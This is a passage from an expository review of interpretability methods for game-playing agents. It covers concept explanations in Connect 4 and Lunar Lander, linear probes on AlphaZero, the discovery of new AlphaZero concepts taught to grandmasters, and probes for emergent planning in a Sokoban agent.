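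The sentences come from expert-written templates, one for each combination of concepts. Simple rules, such as checking whether a counter blocks three in a row, determine which concepts apply to each training example. For Connect 4, the researchers collected about 328,000 moves from an expert agent and paired each with its correct sentence and eight wrong ones. The trained model returned the correct sentence about 88 per cent of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

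The same model can help train an agent through *reward shaping*, which gives extra rewards before the end of a game. If the model retrieves a sentence containing a concept, the agent receives a reward for that move. In Connect 4, these rewards were 1 for three in a row or for taking the centre, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. The researchers chose the values by trying many combinations.

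With shaping, a Connect 4 agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent that received no intermediate rewards, according to the paper's text. A figure caption gives the reduction as about 200 training steps, but the larger figure is more plausible because the runs lasted around 400,000 steps. In Lunar Lander, the agent with shaping learned about as fast as one with the game's existing expert-designed rewards, from which the researchers had taken their concepts.

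These results show that rewarding the concepts can speed up learning, but they give less reason to use the embedding. The rules that labelled the training examples could have triggered the rewards directly, without the retrieval errors.

To test the sentences on people, the researchers recruited 75 novices for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, and played three more. The table gives the average change in score, but the two games use different scales.

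| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The values of the actions | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts from State2Explanation | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Concepts, filtered | – | 0.03 |
| Concepts, grouped over time | – | 0.10 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | – | 0.16 |

In Connect 4, the concept sentences led to significantly more improvement than no explanation, the action alone or its value. In Lunar Lander, they helped only after the researchers shortened them. The original sentences typically listed several concepts and changed little from one moment to the next. Filtering kept only the urgent concepts, such as correcting a dangerous tilt. Grouping combined a repeated pattern into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps. The method therefore deals with part of the time problem,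 but it only summarises repeated patterns and leaves out moves whose importance depends on a later move.

The scores may exaggerate how much people's play improved, because they came from the same reward functions as the concepts. A Connect 4 participant who had learned to value the centre earned points for playing there, whether or not it led to a win. Participants' own impressions were no more reliable, since people in every group, including those who saw no explanations, tended to believe they had improved.

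State2Explanation describes a move and its situation, but the experiments don't establish that it explains why the agent chose the move. The embedding model never receives the agent's activations. Suppose one agent plays column 4 to block an opponent's win, and another plays column 4 whenever it is free. If both make this move in the same position, they get the same sentence about blocking a win. To find out whether the threat affects an agent's choice, a researcher would have to remove the threat from the board and see whether the agent still plays column 4.

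The sentences may be more accurate for an agent trained with the shaped rewards, because it received points for those concepts. But it could still have learned a shortcut that usually earns the points.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers have to examine an agent's network to find out whether it represents a concept. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search program. The network gives a probability for each move and predicts the result of the game, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have copied concepts from human games.

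A concept in this study is any function that computes a number from a chess position. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for qualities such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including one for whether a player has two bishops. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations at every block of layers and at many stages of the network's training. A penalty on the weights made each probe use only a small part of a block's 16,384 activations.

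The positions came from a fixed collection of human games, so a change in the results can't come from AlphaZero visiting different positions. For comparison, the researchers trained some probes to predict concepts from the raw board, to see what the network had added, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

Many concepts became easier to predict during training, often starting around step 32,000 of 1,000,000. After 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth block accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy increased with depth throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before the search begins.

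The choice of layer matters here, as it does for image classifiers. Threats and differences in material were easiest to predict from early layers and much harder to predict from later ones. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who examined only the last layer could conclude that the network had never represented it.

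Some of the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's score probably reflect a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluate unfinished exchanges. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe favoured White too strongly in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out, while AlphaZero's network has more reason to take them into account.

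None of these results shows that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. The researchers also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of a game's result, and found that material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. This relates the concepts to an output, but only by correlation.

McGrath and colleagues point out that changing the board is not always a clean test either, because one change can affect two concepts at once. Suppose a queen is under attack but also shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety removes the threat to it but puts the king in check. Changing the activations avoids this problem, but may produce activations that no real position would.

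### New concepts from contrasted lines of play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help solve a task, and represent it as a direction in activation space. Their method takes positions and the lines of play that AlphaZero's search considered, and returns directions with example positions that illustrate them.

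The researchers assume that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because of some concept. For every step *t*, they require

*v* · *a*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *a*ₜ⁻,

where *a*ₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and *a*ₜ⁻ is the activation in a rejected one. They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Among the directions that meet the requirement, they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. As printed, this condition would allow a vector of zeros, so the calculation needs something extra, such as a minimum difference between the two sides.

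For example, suppose the preferred line produces the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the rejected line produces (1, 1) and (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). If the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at each step, the solution is *v* = (1, 0), which scores it higher by 1 at the first step and by 2 at the second.

This method deals with a difficulty that TCAV leaves open, because the concept must distinguish whole lines of play and the rejected lines supply the alternatives. However, it requires an agent that searches, and it describes lines that the agent considered but may never play.

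As with a CAV trained on few examples, the method can find a vector even where there is no general concept. The researchers therefore applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, and tested whether it then chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games served as the comparison. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
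- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector better than directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

The novelty filter measures whether a direction is typical of positions from human games, which is only a rough guide to whether people know the idea.

Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero uses a concept by moving its activations towards the concept's vector and checking the network's preferred move. They used labelled sets of strategic puzzles, each about a known human concept. The change could raise the share of puzzles that the network solved, and vectors that had done better on held-out positions gave larger improvements. Because the output changed in the expected direction, this is evidence that the network uses these concepts. The formula for moving the activations also shrinks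 the original ones, which could affect the result, but it does so equally for good and bad vectors, so it can't explain the difference between them. The test covered only known concepts, so it doesn't show that the network uses the newly discovered ones.

Four chess grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

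| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

Each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. All four players improved, but the later puzzles may have been easier. Nobody studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and that version learned more from concept positions than from random ones.

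The concepts have no simple names. The researchers describe one as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. This description could fit many chess positions, so a reader can't easily check whether a new position shows the concept. In one of the concept's puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats, because the advanced pawn will be a weakness later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four after.

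### Future moves in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no separate search program or explicit model of its environment. It plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead is useful. The agent's network has a memory and processes each state three times before the agent acts.

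The researchers call an agent a planner if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they defined two concepts for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

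Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The current board doesn't directly show these values, so the researchers had to wait until the agent finished a game to label its earlier states. With these labels, a probe on the activations of a single step can test for a concept that concerns many later steps.

The probes take the activations for one square and return one of the five values. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, so a probe needs only 160 weights, which leaves it little capacity to compute a plan itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. As a control, they trained similar probes on the raw board.

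Simple accuracy would be misleading because the agent never visits many squares. If 80 per cent of the labels were "never", a probe that always gave this answer would be 80 per cent accurate. Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score, which gives each of the five values equal weight. The same probe would score about 0.18 out of 1.

The probes on the agent's activations did far better than those on the raw board in all three layers. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input made little difference, so the information about a square's future is mostly stored at that square.

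When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the paths grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and several grew at the same time. In another, the agent first represented a short route that couldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates and revises plans, although some paths had gaps.

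Successfully probing for an agent's future moves is not enough to show that it plans. An agent that always followed the left wall would move predictably, so a probe might read its future moves from its activations even if the agent never compared routes. The connected paths could also be a by-product that does not affect the agent's choice of next move.

Bush and colleagues changed the plan representations inside the network. They report that they could steer the agent to form and carry out plans they chose, and conclude that the plans have a causal effect on its behaviour. The early AlphaZero probes lacked this step. It also goes further than a TCAV score, because the agent acts on the changed activation and the researchers can watch where it goes. They also found that the plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before a move, as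 one would expect if it used that computation to plan.

The method depends on a good guess about which concepts to test. Sokoban makes this easier than many tasks because each move affects only nearby squares and the network's layers preserve the layout of the board. A language model or a robot may have no such spatial layout in which to represent its plans. Steering also doesn't rule out entanglement. A direction for "push this box left" could also contain information about the target on the left, and the agent might change its route because of either one. One way to separate the two would be to repeat the intervention on boards where the box has to go left but its target is elsewhere.
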